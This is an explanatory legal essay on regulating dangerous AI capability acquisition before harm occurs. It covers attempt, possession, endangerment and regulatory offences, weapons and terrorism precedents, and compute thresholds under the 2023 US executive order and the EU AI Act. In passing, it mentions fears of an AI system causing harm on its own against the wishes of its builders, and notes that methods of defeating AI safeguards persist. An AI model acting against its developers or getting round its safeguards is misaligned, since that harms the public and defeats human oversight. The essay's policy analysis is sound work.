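# Regulating dangerous AI capability acquisition before any harm occurs

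## Harm, attempt and preparation: the legal choices

The regulation of dangerous AI capability acquisition concerns the steps by which a developer comes to have a dangerous AI system, and whether the law should forbid or punish those steps before anyone suffers harm. The steps include gathering large amounts of computing power, training a model that could help someone attack computer networks, and pursuing research aimed at artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Governments began in 2023 with reporting duties. By 2026, the proposals included bills that would make some of these steps crimes. The proposals can be compared by the act each one forbids, the measurable fact or event that triggers the rule, and the state of mind a prosecutor would have to prove.

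Suppose a company leases a very large cluster of AI chips, trains a model on it, and finds in testing that the model can plan and carry out serious cyberattacks. The company keeps the model on servers it controls and has not attacked or deceived anyone. Leaving aside any statute written for AI, it has almost certainly committed no offence under the general criminal law of the United States or England.

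### Why the law of attempt does not reach the developer

Criminal law punishes some people who have harmed nobody, mainly through attempt, the offence of trying to commit another crime. Attempt requires an intent to commit that crime and an act close enough to completing it, and legal systems differ mostly over how close the act must be.

The best-known answer in the United States is in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures. The Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the Code in 1962 and later republished it with notes. The Code has no legal force of its own, but by the Institute's count it had influenced the criminal codes of 34 states by 1983. Under it, a person who has not yet finished acting commits an attempt by taking a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step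 must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. A treatise section on the *Model Penal Code* describes this as a deliberate widening of the law of attempt. Courts applying the Code look at what the accused has already done, whereas common-law courts had looked at how much the accused still had to do.

In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires that a person intend the offence and do an act "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The Act does not define that phrase further. If there is enough evidence in law to support a finding that the act went far enough, whether it did is a question of fact, so two juries could reasonably disagree about similar conduct. The phrase does make clear that mere preparation is not an attempt.

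A prosecutor might have some success in arguing that the developer's conduct went far enough to count as an attempt, since months of training on a leased cluster are a substantial step. *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, a section of the same treatise, also records a common-law principle that the more serious the crime, the earlier the law should step in, and few crimes would be more serious than an AI-driven catastrophe. The case fails because of the difficulty of proving what the developer intended and identifying the offence it was supposedly attempting.

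The developer wants a capable model, and probably revenue, not a catastrophe. The Code generally requires purpose for an attempt, with a narrow exception for someone who has done everything needed and believes the harmful result will now follow. Hawaii's version, the State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* provisions of 1972, covers conduct "intended or known to cause" the result. That wouldn't cover the developer either, because the Code treats a person as knowing a result only when they are aware that it is practically certain. An executive who privately puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty may be behaving appallingly, but does not meet that standard.

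*Unsettled Law* (2024) argues more broadly that the mental element could leave developers effectively immune from almost all criminal liability while users go to prison, because developers have no particular knowledge of what a generative model will produce for a given user. That seems right for attempt but too strong for criminal law as a whole, since some offences require no intent.

A prosecutor could drop the catastrophe and charge the company with attempting what it plainly did intend, which was to build a model with strong attack abilities. Intent would then be easy to prove, but the charge would fail because building such a model is not a crime under general law, and nobody can be guilty of attempting something lawful. The English Act makes this explicit by limiting attempt, with minor exceptions, to offences that a court could try on indictment, the procedure for more serious crimes.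 Conspiracy, or agreeing to commit a crime, can arise earlier than attempt but also needs a criminal object. The position would be different if the company meant to launch an attack itself, because the Act has a special rule for attempts at offences under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which extends to some cases where English courts could not try the completed offence.

If a legislature made it a serious crime to build a defined kind of AI system, attempting to build one would ordinarily be a crime too. Leasing a computing cluster to train such a system might then count as a substantial step toward the crime, or as more than merely preparatory, even if the statute did not mention clusters.

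### Offences that do not wait for harm

Legislatures that want to act earlier, or to dispense with intent to cause the final harm, have four main kinds of offence available.

A *preparatory offence* is complete at an early step, such as acquiring materials, whether or not anyone attempts the later crime. English common law once had a general offence of procuring materials for crime. Parliament abolished it in the Criminal Attempts Act, which also created a narrow preparatory offence of interfering with a vehicle intending that somebody steal it, steal from it or drive it away. Weapons and terrorism statutes contain more serious examples. To catch the developer, a legislature would have to specify the step, such as leasing more than a set amount of computing power, and the purpose the prosecutor must prove. If that purpose is to commit some later crime, the intent problem remains. If it is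 to train a model of a listed kind, the lease and an internal project plan might prove the whole case.

A *possession offence* punishes having a forbidden item, sometimes only above a set quantity or without a lawful purpose. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained the item, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to give it up. Here the item would be the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The prosecutor would have to show that the company held the weights and that the model belonged to the forbidden class, and probably that the company knew this. Declining to run the last test would be a poor defence, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it is false.

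Defining the class is harder. The Code bans outright only weapons such as bombs and machine guns, and other implements for causing serious injury that have no common lawful purpose. For ordinary tools commonly used in crime, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant's purpose was to use them criminally. A model that finds software flaws looks more like a tool, since people who repair software want it too. A workable possession offence would need a measured threshold, an exemption for authorised holders, or both.

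An *endangerment offence* punishes the creation of an unjustified risk, whether or not harm follows. Of the existing types of offence, it comes closest to covering the developer. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. It also makes it an offence to recklessly risk a catastrophe, which the American Law Institute called an innovation in American law. The listed means include explosions, floods and poison gas, and a catch-all covers other ways of causing widespread injury or damage. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to disable a power grid fits the catch-all.

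The argument would be difficult to win. The prosecutor would need to show that a model stored on the company's own servers created a substantial risk, that no benefit or safeguard justified the risk, and that the company's conduct was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in its position. The last point looks very weak if several competitors hold similar models behind similar safeguards. The penalty is also oddly small, since recklessly risking a catastrophe is a misdemeanour that becomes a felony only if the catastrophe happens.

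A *regulatory offence* is the breach of a duty to notify, test, obtain a licence or take precautions. Liability is often strict, so the prosecutor need not prove intent or even carelessness. If the law required large training runs to be registered, the evidence of a breach would be a record of the run and the absence of a registration.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict liability where developers create AI agents (systems that act with some independence) that cause systemic risks to society. It compares this to chemical manufacturing, where a firm can be liable for pollutants that reach a river, whatever it intended. The paper concedes an objection: researchers are already trying to make these systems safe, and methods of defeating safeguards persist after more than twenty years of adversarial research. Developers cannot use a technique that nobody has found, even under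 threat of conviction. The analogy also fits the escape of something harmful better than the acquisition of a dangerous capability. The developer in the example has released nothing, so a rule modelled on pollution would not cover it unless the rule also required precautions beforehand.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code would limit strict liability by treating an offence without a mental element as a "violation", which is not a crime and carries no sentence heavier than a fine. The reasoning is that a criminal conviction condemns the offender, and a person without fault does not deserve condemnation. If the prosecutor charges and proves at least negligence, heavier criminal penalties become available.

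Regulatory duties can make it easier to convict a company. For most ordinary crimes, the Code permits a corporation's conviction only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. No such finding is necessary if the corporation fails to carry out a specific duty imposed on it by law. The employee with primary responsibility for that duty can also be personally liable if the failure was reckless.

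### Recklessness and presumptions

Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the accused must have seen it. The subjective test requires that the accused was aware of the risk, while the objective test requires only that a reasonable person would have been. Crosby, a law lecturer at the University of Teesside, traces the subjective test in English law to *R v Cunningham* (1957) and the objective test to *Caldwell*, which the House of Lords decided in the early 1980s. The Lords abandoned *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003), an arson case. According to the case report in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, they thought it neither moral nor just to convict a defendant, least of all a child, because someone else would have noticed the danger. The Model Penal Code makes the same distinction but limits recklessness to conscious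 disregard of a risk and treats a person who merely should have noticed it as negligent.

The English test for recklessness requires that the defendant was aware of the risk and that taking it was unreasonable. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions* describes the second requirement as a judgement about the circumstances of each case. A jury could perhaps find it unreasonable to take even a small risk of enormous harm. The Code requires a "substantial" risk, which makes it easier for the defence to argue that a small chance of harm is not enough.

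Proving a developer's awareness under the subjective test depends on documents. A test report showing that the model broke into a simulated bank, followed by an email telling staff to carry on, would be strong evidence. The serious drawback of the subjective test as a tool of AI policy is that it can reward companies for not testing their models, since a company that ran no tests would leave less evidence. Crosby notes another form of recklessness in the case law, indifference to whether a risk exists at all, which fairly well describes a company that doesn't test its model. An objective test would remove the reward for not testing, but it would require a jury to decide what a reasonable AI developer does, in a field where practice is still unsettled.

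Legislators can ease such problems of proof with a *presumption*, a rule that treats one proved fact as establishing another. For example, the Code's endangerment offence presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if the person holding the gun thought it was unloaded. An AI statute might similarly presume that anyone who trains a model above a certain size is aware of a grave risk.

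How much this helps the prosecutor depends on the kind of presumption. Under the Code's general rule, the jury *may* infer the presumed fact from the proved one but must still be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt, so the prosecution keeps the burden of proof. A stronger rebuttable presumption would shift the burden to the developer, which would have to show that it was not aware of the risk. Similarly, under the Code's prohibited weapons rules, a defendant who claims to have kept a bomb purely as a curio must prove it on the balance of probabilities. If the developer may not rebut the presumption at all, the offence in practice no longer requires awareness. The Institute acknowledges in its notes that some of the Code's own weapons presumptions raise serious constitutional questions, and that the Supreme Court had restricted when burdens could be shifted onto defendants without settling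 exactly where the limit lay.

### Five legal responses

Public argument about AI bills often runs together five different things. Applied to the developer, they look like this:

- A **reporting duty** leaves the company free to train its model, provided it tells an authority what it is doing.
- A **licence** requirement reverses the starting point, so that training is unlawful until an authority permits it.
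- A **power to order a halt** leaves training lawful until an official intervenes. It is of little use if the official learns of the training run too late.
- A **civil penalty** is a sum of money that a regulator or court imposes for a breach, without a criminal conviction.
- A **crime** exposes the company to conviction, and possibly its executives to prison.

These approaches can be combined, which causes much of the confusion. A legislature can back a reporting duty with a civil penalty or a prison sentence. A bill that would jail executives for defying a halt order would not make training itself a crime, because training would remain lawful until the order arrived.

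The choice of penalty is disputed. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer on the forum LessWrong, considers proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) by defining it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. It argues that a rule that depends on the outcome cannot operate until it is too late. The lawyer prefers strict liability for crossing a precise line beforehand, and points out that European regulators can already fine companies for inadequate data security. But the lawyer also fears that companies will treat fines as a cost of doing business. Strict liability could not be enforced with prison instead of weak fines under the American Law Institute's scheme, which rules out imprisonment without proof of fault. Much larger fines would avoid this conflict, but it is hard to say whether they would deter a company that expects enormous profits.

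Proposals often draw such a line at a compute threshold or a capability threshold. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which a rule applies. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of that ability, judged by tests, at which a rule or a company's own commitment applies. Training compute and dangerous capabilities are both *precursors*, things the law regulates because they bring a forbidden system closer. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to examine. The essay nevertheless favours capability thresholds, though it expects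 policymakers to settle for compute because it is easier to measure, and companies to design around whatever number policymakers choose.

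## How the law came to punish preparation in other fields, 1946 to 2022

Governments regulated precursors long before anyone trained a large AI model. The closest parallels to AI are the offences covering nuclear material, biological agents, chemical weapons, terrorism and hacking tools. All can apply before anyone suffers harm, but they differ considerably in how they treat people who have a lawful reason for doing what a criminal might do.

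### Nuclear material

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. Under the version now in the U.S. Code, nobody may acquire, own, possess or transfer "special nuclear material", which covers plutonium and enriched uranium, without a licence. The Act sets no minimum quantity, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, can exempt particular quantities, uses or users if this would not threaten national defence or create an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. It must refuse any licence that would do either. Universities and companies with peaceful projects can apply, since *42 USC 2073* authorises licences for research and development.

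The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the holder was planning a bomb. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections*, a wilful breach carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, but the basic crime doesn't require hostile intent. A licensing offence of this kind avoids the problem of intent that defeats a charge of attempt against an AI developer.

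The U.S. Code makes it unlawful for anyone outside the government's own programme to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire or possess one. The ban also applies to Americans abroad, and violations carry a sentence of 25 years to life. Congress added the wording about development and the heavier sentence in 2004. Before then, making an atomic weapon without authority carried the same maximum sentence as possessing plutonium without a licence.

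The same legislation also covers individuals at firms that build certain licensed nuclear facilities or supply parts for them. A director, officer or employee commits a crime by knowingly and wilfully breaking a rule or licence condition if the breach could have significantly impaired a basic component had nobody noticed it, even if no radiation escapes. This is perhaps the most useful of the nuclear offences as a model for dealing with AI companies that ignore their safety obligations, because it combines a regulatory duty with personal fault and a risk of serious failure.

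### Biological agents

The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* implemented the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, in American law. It created 18 U.S.C. § 175(a), which makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life in prison. Congress added that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research.

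This left a gap when prosecutors could not prove why someone had a dangerous agent. In October 2001, shortly after letters containing anthrax killed people in the United States, Congress added section 175(b). The section makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess an agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. Peaceful purposes include preventive medicine, protection and genuine research. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this prohibition as broader than the one in section 175(a).

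If a laboratory needs a few milligrams of a toxin for an experiment and police find a kilogram in its freezer, the type of toxin may be justifiable, but the quantity probably isn't. If police find a small sample of a highly lethal agent in the garage of someone with no research project, the type alone might be enough to convict. Section 175(b) sets no limit in grams, so a jury has to compare what the person had with what a peaceful project would reasonably need.

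That test is objective, which can produce odd results. A sincere scientist who keeps far too much could be guilty, whereas someone who secretly plans to poison people but holds a quantity that fits their day job might escape section 175(b), and prosecutors would then have to prove the plan under section 175(a). The word "knowingly" clearly applies to the possession, but the text is less clear on whether the holder must also know that the type or quantity is unjustified. Because the lack of justification is part of the definition of the offence, the prosecution would ordinarily have to prove it. This is more favourable to the accused than the Model Penal Code's rule for bombs, under which the owner must prove that the bomb was a curio.

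An exception covers biological agents in their natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted. Without it, the law might have applied to a farmer who knew there was anthrax in the soil.

Congress also changed the more serious offence in 2001. The definition of "for use as a weapon", which originally excluded peaceful purposes, now includes possession for anything other than a peaceful purpose. A prosecutor can therefore seek a life sentence without proving a plan to use the agent in an attack.

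A neighbouring provision, section 175b, relies much less on judgement. It bars certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing any agent on an official list. It also punishes anyone who transfers a listed agent to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is not registered. It is easier for a scientist to check a list and a register before acting than to predict whether a justification will count as reasonable.

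### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, also makes purpose central. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), which implements the convention, forbids anyone to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

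The definition is very broad. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage of producing one. Household bleach could be a cleaning product or a chemical weapon, depending on why a person has it. The offence carries any term of years in prison, or life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone dies as a result. The government can also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, which requires a lower standard of proof, or an injunction against someone who is preparing to commit the offence.

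The Convention also sets numerical thresholds, mostly to determine what must be declared. Its three schedules group chemicals roughly by how much legitimate use they have, from nerve agents such as sarin in Schedule 1 to common industrial chemicals such as phosgene in Schedule 3. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. A laboratory making less than 100 grams a year for medical or research purposes need not declare it. Plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals must make declarations above one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne, depending on the chemical, and plants producing Schedule 3 chemicals must do so above 30 tonnes.

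The implementing Act of 1998, in the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (1998), deals with record-keeping violations separately from chemical weapons offences. A factory that produces 31 tonnes of phosgene without declaring it breaks a reporting rule, but the failure to declare does not make the phosgene a chemical weapon. A single flask of a toxic chemical may well meet the statutory definition if its owner plans to poison a neighbour with it. AI legislation could use the same division, with a compute threshold for who must report and a different test for who has committed a serious crime.

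### Terrorism and hacking tools

Section 5 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2006* created a preparatory offence that depends almost entirely on intent. A person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty if they engage in "any conduct in preparation" for doing so, which could include buying a train ticket. The prosecutor need not identify a target or a particular plan. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

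According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, section 5 was needed because neither attempt nor conspiracy covered someone preparing alone, and both required a specific offence rather than a general intention to commit terrorism. Lowe, who has written on the evidence needed for section 5, adds that police can consider arresting a suspect at the preparatory stage, which may prevent the attack. An offence like this needs no separate defence for legitimate work, because it applies only to people who intend terrorism. For the same reason, it would not cover an AI company that intends only to sell a product.

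Parliament added section 3A to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in 2006. The current provision makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending that somebody use it for a hacking offence, or to supply one believing that it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The original wording covered people who obtained a tool to pass on to others but omitted those who obtained one for their own use. Parliament closed that gap in 2015.

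Security professionals use many of the same tools as criminals, and section 3A has no express exemption for them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance says that possession alone is not an offence and that suspicion of misuse does not amount to belief. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the maker developed the tool solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, whether it has wide legitimate use, and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted group of security professionals or posted it openly. CyberUp, in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020), argued that researchers would remain exposed without a change in the law. That seems fair, since guidance affects decisions to prosecute but does not change the offence.

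An "article" under section 3A includes any program or data in electronic form, so the weights of an AI model would probably count. A company that built a model with strong hacking abilities and kept it on its own servers would not be guilty unless it intended someone to use the model for a hacking offence. If the company published the weights while believing that criminals were likely to use them, a prosecutor would have an arguable case. It's less clear whether giving customers online access to the model without the weights would count as supplying an article.

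| Offence | Forbidden act | Mental element | Quantity threshold | Room for legitimate work | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear material | Possessing or dealing in it without a licence | Wilful breach | None in the Act, but the regulator can exempt quantities | Licence or exemption | 10 years, or life with hostile intent |
| US atomic weapons | Developing, making, acquiring or possessing one | Knowledge | None | Government programme only | Life (minimum 25 years) |
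| Section 175(a), biological weapons | Developing, acquiring or possessing an agent for use as a weapon | Knowledge, and a non-peaceful purpose | None | Peaceful purposes fall outside the offence | Life |
| Section 175(b), biological agents | Possessing an unjustified type or quantity | Knowing possession | No figure; depends on reasonable peaceful need | Reasonable justification | 10 years |
| US chemical weapons | Developing, acquiring, possessing or using one | Knowledge; the intended purpose also matters | No figure; type and quantity must fit the purpose | Listed permitted purposes | Any term of years; life or death penalty if someone dies |
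| UK terrorism, section 5 | Any preparatory conduct | Intention to commit or assist terrorism | None | No separate defence | Life |
| UK hacking tools, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool | Intention or, for some supply, belief that criminal use is likely | None | No separate defence | 2 years |

### Two convictions overturned on appeal

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the property of her husband's mistress, who suffered a minor burn to the thumb. According to the American Society of International Law, Bond pleaded guilty to possessing and using a chemical weapon, among other offences. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States* begins with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas, an injury far more serious than the one Bond caused.

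The Court overturned the conviction in 2014. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the majority wanted a clear indication that Congress meant the statute to cover purely local crimes, and found none. They also thought that an ordinary speaker would not call what Bond had spread a chemical weapon. Willamette Law Online's *Bond v. United States* (2014) lists six justices in the majority. The other three agreed that the conviction should be overturned but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, their reason was that the treaty power did not give the federal government authority to punish her. Justice Scalia, one of the three, considered it obvious that the words of the statute covered her conduct.

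Scalia's reading of the text was stronger, but the majority's result was more sensible. The drafters had used a very broad definition to cover any new poison, and prosecutors then applied it to a domestic feud. An AI statute that defined a forbidden system by everything it might be capable of could also be applied too broadly. Developers could not count on a court to narrow it, though, because *Bond* relied heavily on the division of power between Congress and the states, and training a frontier model on thousands of chips does not seem like a purely local crime.

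In *R v Zafar* (2008), the English Court of Appeal considered section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000. The section, reproduced in the National Archives' *Altimimi, R. v*, punishes possession of an article in circumstances giving rise to a reasonable suspicion that it is for a purpose connected with terrorism. Four Bradford University students and an Essex schoolboy had extremist material, and the prosecution alleged that they planned to train and then commit terrorist acts in Afghanistan. The defendants argued on appeal, according to the New Law Journal, that the offence required a direct connection between the article and an intended act of terrorism.

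The Court of Appeal quashed all five convictions. According to the Times law report *Regina v Zafar; Regina v Malik; Regina v Raja; Regina v Iqbal* (2008), the circumstances had to raise a reasonable suspicion that the person intended the article *to be used* to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. Reading propaganda and becoming more extreme was not enough. The New Law Journal's *Appeal courts clears men of "thought crimes"* (2008) describes the defendants as "intoxicated" by the material, but the evidence did not show that they meant to act on it.

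*Zafar* is particularly relevant to AI because most of what a developer possesses is information. A company might have papers on dangerous capabilities, training data about pathogens and code for testing cyberattacks. All of these are connected in some sense with catastrophe, but a safety team would have them too. An offence of possessing anything "connected with" a forbidden system would therefore have to require a much closer link between the item and building that system.

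### Is it fair to punish people before they cause harm?

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the philosopher Douglas Husak proposes four conditions for offences that punish the creation of risk. The risk must be substantial, and the prohibition must actually reduce it. The eventual harm must be one the state could punish a person for causing deliberately. The offender must also be culpable with respect to that harm, not merely for breaking a rule.

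The ban on private atomic weapons passes Husak's test fairly easily. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act does well on culpability, since the offender must intend terrorism, but it can apply to conduct that creates very little risk, such as buying a train ticket. The nuclear licensing offence has the opposite weakness. Unlicensed plutonium is dangerous, but its holder can face ten years in prison without any thought of harming anybody. The test would probably require prosecutors to show that the holder was at least reckless about an accident or theft.

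In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. But they argue that this duty does not by itself justify every offence that might help prevent harm, and they are wary of broad preparatory and possession offences. Part of their concern is that someone who has only begun to prepare can still change their mind, and punishing them at that point risks treating them as a danger to be managed instead of a person responsible for their own choices.

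The objection is that the law punishes people for what they might do. It has some force even against section 5, where the suspect has a terrible plan. It is stronger when the law applies to an AI developer who has no such plan to abandon and would go to prison because of what a model, a thief or a future customer might do.

Defenders of early intervention reply that some harms are too large and permanent for the law to wait until they happen. A court can imprison a burglar and compensate the victim, but it could do very little after a nuclear explosion in a city and nothing after human extinction. Deterrence also works badly if the person responsible expects to die in the disaster or doesn't believe it will happen. Even a modest probability of such an outcome could justify substantial restrictions.

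The size of the possible harm is a good reason to intervene early, but less obviously a reason to imprison people. If the imagined harm is large enough, the argument will support forbidding almost anything conceivably connected to it, including research that makes the harm less likely. Husak's requirement that a prohibition should reduce the risk is useful because the legislature must then show that stopping one company would not simply move the work to a less careful one. The size of the harm also supports licensing, inspection and orders to halt at least as strongly as criminal punishment. These measures can stop dangerous work without a finding that anyone is blameworthy. Prison is easier to defend for people who deliberately evade these measures, or who carry on after seeing evidence of serious danger.

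### How well does the weapons comparison fit AI?

Advocates of strict AI controls, including the sponsors of a later bill in Congress, often compare AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful but weakest on civilian use. Fissile material has peaceful uses, and the U.S. Code (2023) lists widespread participation in peaceful atomic energy among the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. But few organisations need plutonium or enriched uranium, and those that do expect to deal with a regulator. Advanced chips, by contrast, can forecast weather, design medicines, render films and train AI models, and a company can rent thousands of them from a cloud provider without possessing any.

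Requiring a licence for any AI chip would therefore burden a huge number of people who pose no danger. Licensing only very large clusters or training runs would be closer to the nuclear system, because it would affect far fewer organisations. But legislators would have to choose a threshold and keep revising it, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls as training methods improve, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a given bomb design, which is fixed by physics.

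A limit on quantity makes much less sense for the finished model, because one copy of the weights is enough to make a million more. Biological agents are a better comparison in this respect, since a small live culture can grow into a large one. That may be why it matters that section 175(b) allows a conviction based on the type of agent alone.

A legislature could adapt section 175(b) to make it a crime to possess an AI model "of a type" that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified. The test might work for a narrow model that a group with no protective or medical research programme had trained to make viruses more lethal. It would do little about a general model that can write software, tutor students and help plan a cyberattack. The developer would point to millions of ordinary users and to the defensive uses of the model's cyber abilities. A jury would then have to decide whether the benefits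 justified the risk, a question better suited to a regulator.

The mental elements of these offences also fit AI badly. Someone who possesses plutonium usually knows what it is, but an AI developer may not know what it has made until it tests the finished model, so an offence based on knowledge could apply too late. Some of the people most worried about AI fear a system that causes harm on its own, against the wishes of everyone who built it, and offences aimed at terrorists and poisoners were not designed for that. Nuclear safety law does cover accidents, since the regulator must refuse to license material if the risk to the public is unreasonable, however good the applicant's intentions.

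## Computing power as a legal trigger, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, lawmakers have used training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance, to decide who must report to the government and take precautions.

### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made an early and detailed case for such rules. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The paper focused on the most capable of these models, which *could* threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

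"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. It proposed acting this early because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly.

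The proposal had three parts. Government, industry and outside experts would develop safety standards and keep them current. Developers would register and report their work so that regulators could anticipate new developments. The third part was a way to make developers comply, such as an authority with power to punish breaches, or a requirement for licences to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The paper discussed licensing as an option without settling on it.

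Computing power played a small part in the scheme. The paper suggested that regulators could start with models trained using a very large amount of compute, but it gave no figure and said its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute. It also warned that better data and algorithms could allow developers to build leading models with less compute. The scheme excluded narrow models, such as one built to find the most toxic molecules, because more targeted laws would suit them better.

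### The American reporting duty

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes its compute threshold as the first to take effect anywhere. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests found. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

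Nobody needed permission to train a model of any size. The forbidden act was staying silent about it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it took effect. He could remove the threshold without Congress because Congress had never voted on it. But several American states later wrote the order's 10^26 figure into their own laws.

### How the EU's threshold works

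The European Union put its threshold in legislation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one before the Act was published in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

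That threshold matters only for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its developer used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

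Some general-purpose models fall into a stricter category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if technical tests and benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act *presumes* that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

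The developer must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever happens first. The second alternative moves the duty to an early stage of development. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, says this is because training a large model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources in advance.

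In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is under, the developer must keep monitoring its compute in case the total rises. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30%, so a developer that honestly estimates 0.8 × 10^25 might actually use 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

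A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of showing that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model will lag well behind the leading models. Good safeguards do not count as a rebuttal. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with strong safeguards still presents systemic risk, and the safeguards are how the developer meets its duty to reduce that risk.

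The developer's other duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The developer has a right to see the file and respond before the Commission rejects them. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the category, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new evidence.

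This presumption is stronger than the Model Penal Code's general rule because it shifts the burden to the developer. It is also easier to defend because it concerns a model's capabilities rather than a person's state of mind, and it immediately leads to duties rather than a conviction. The developer also has much better access to the evidence than the Commission does.

### What counts as a breach

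A company can lawfully train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, or even a hundred times that amount, without seeking permission. It breaks the law if it fails to notify the Commission or neglects the duties attached to this category of model: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

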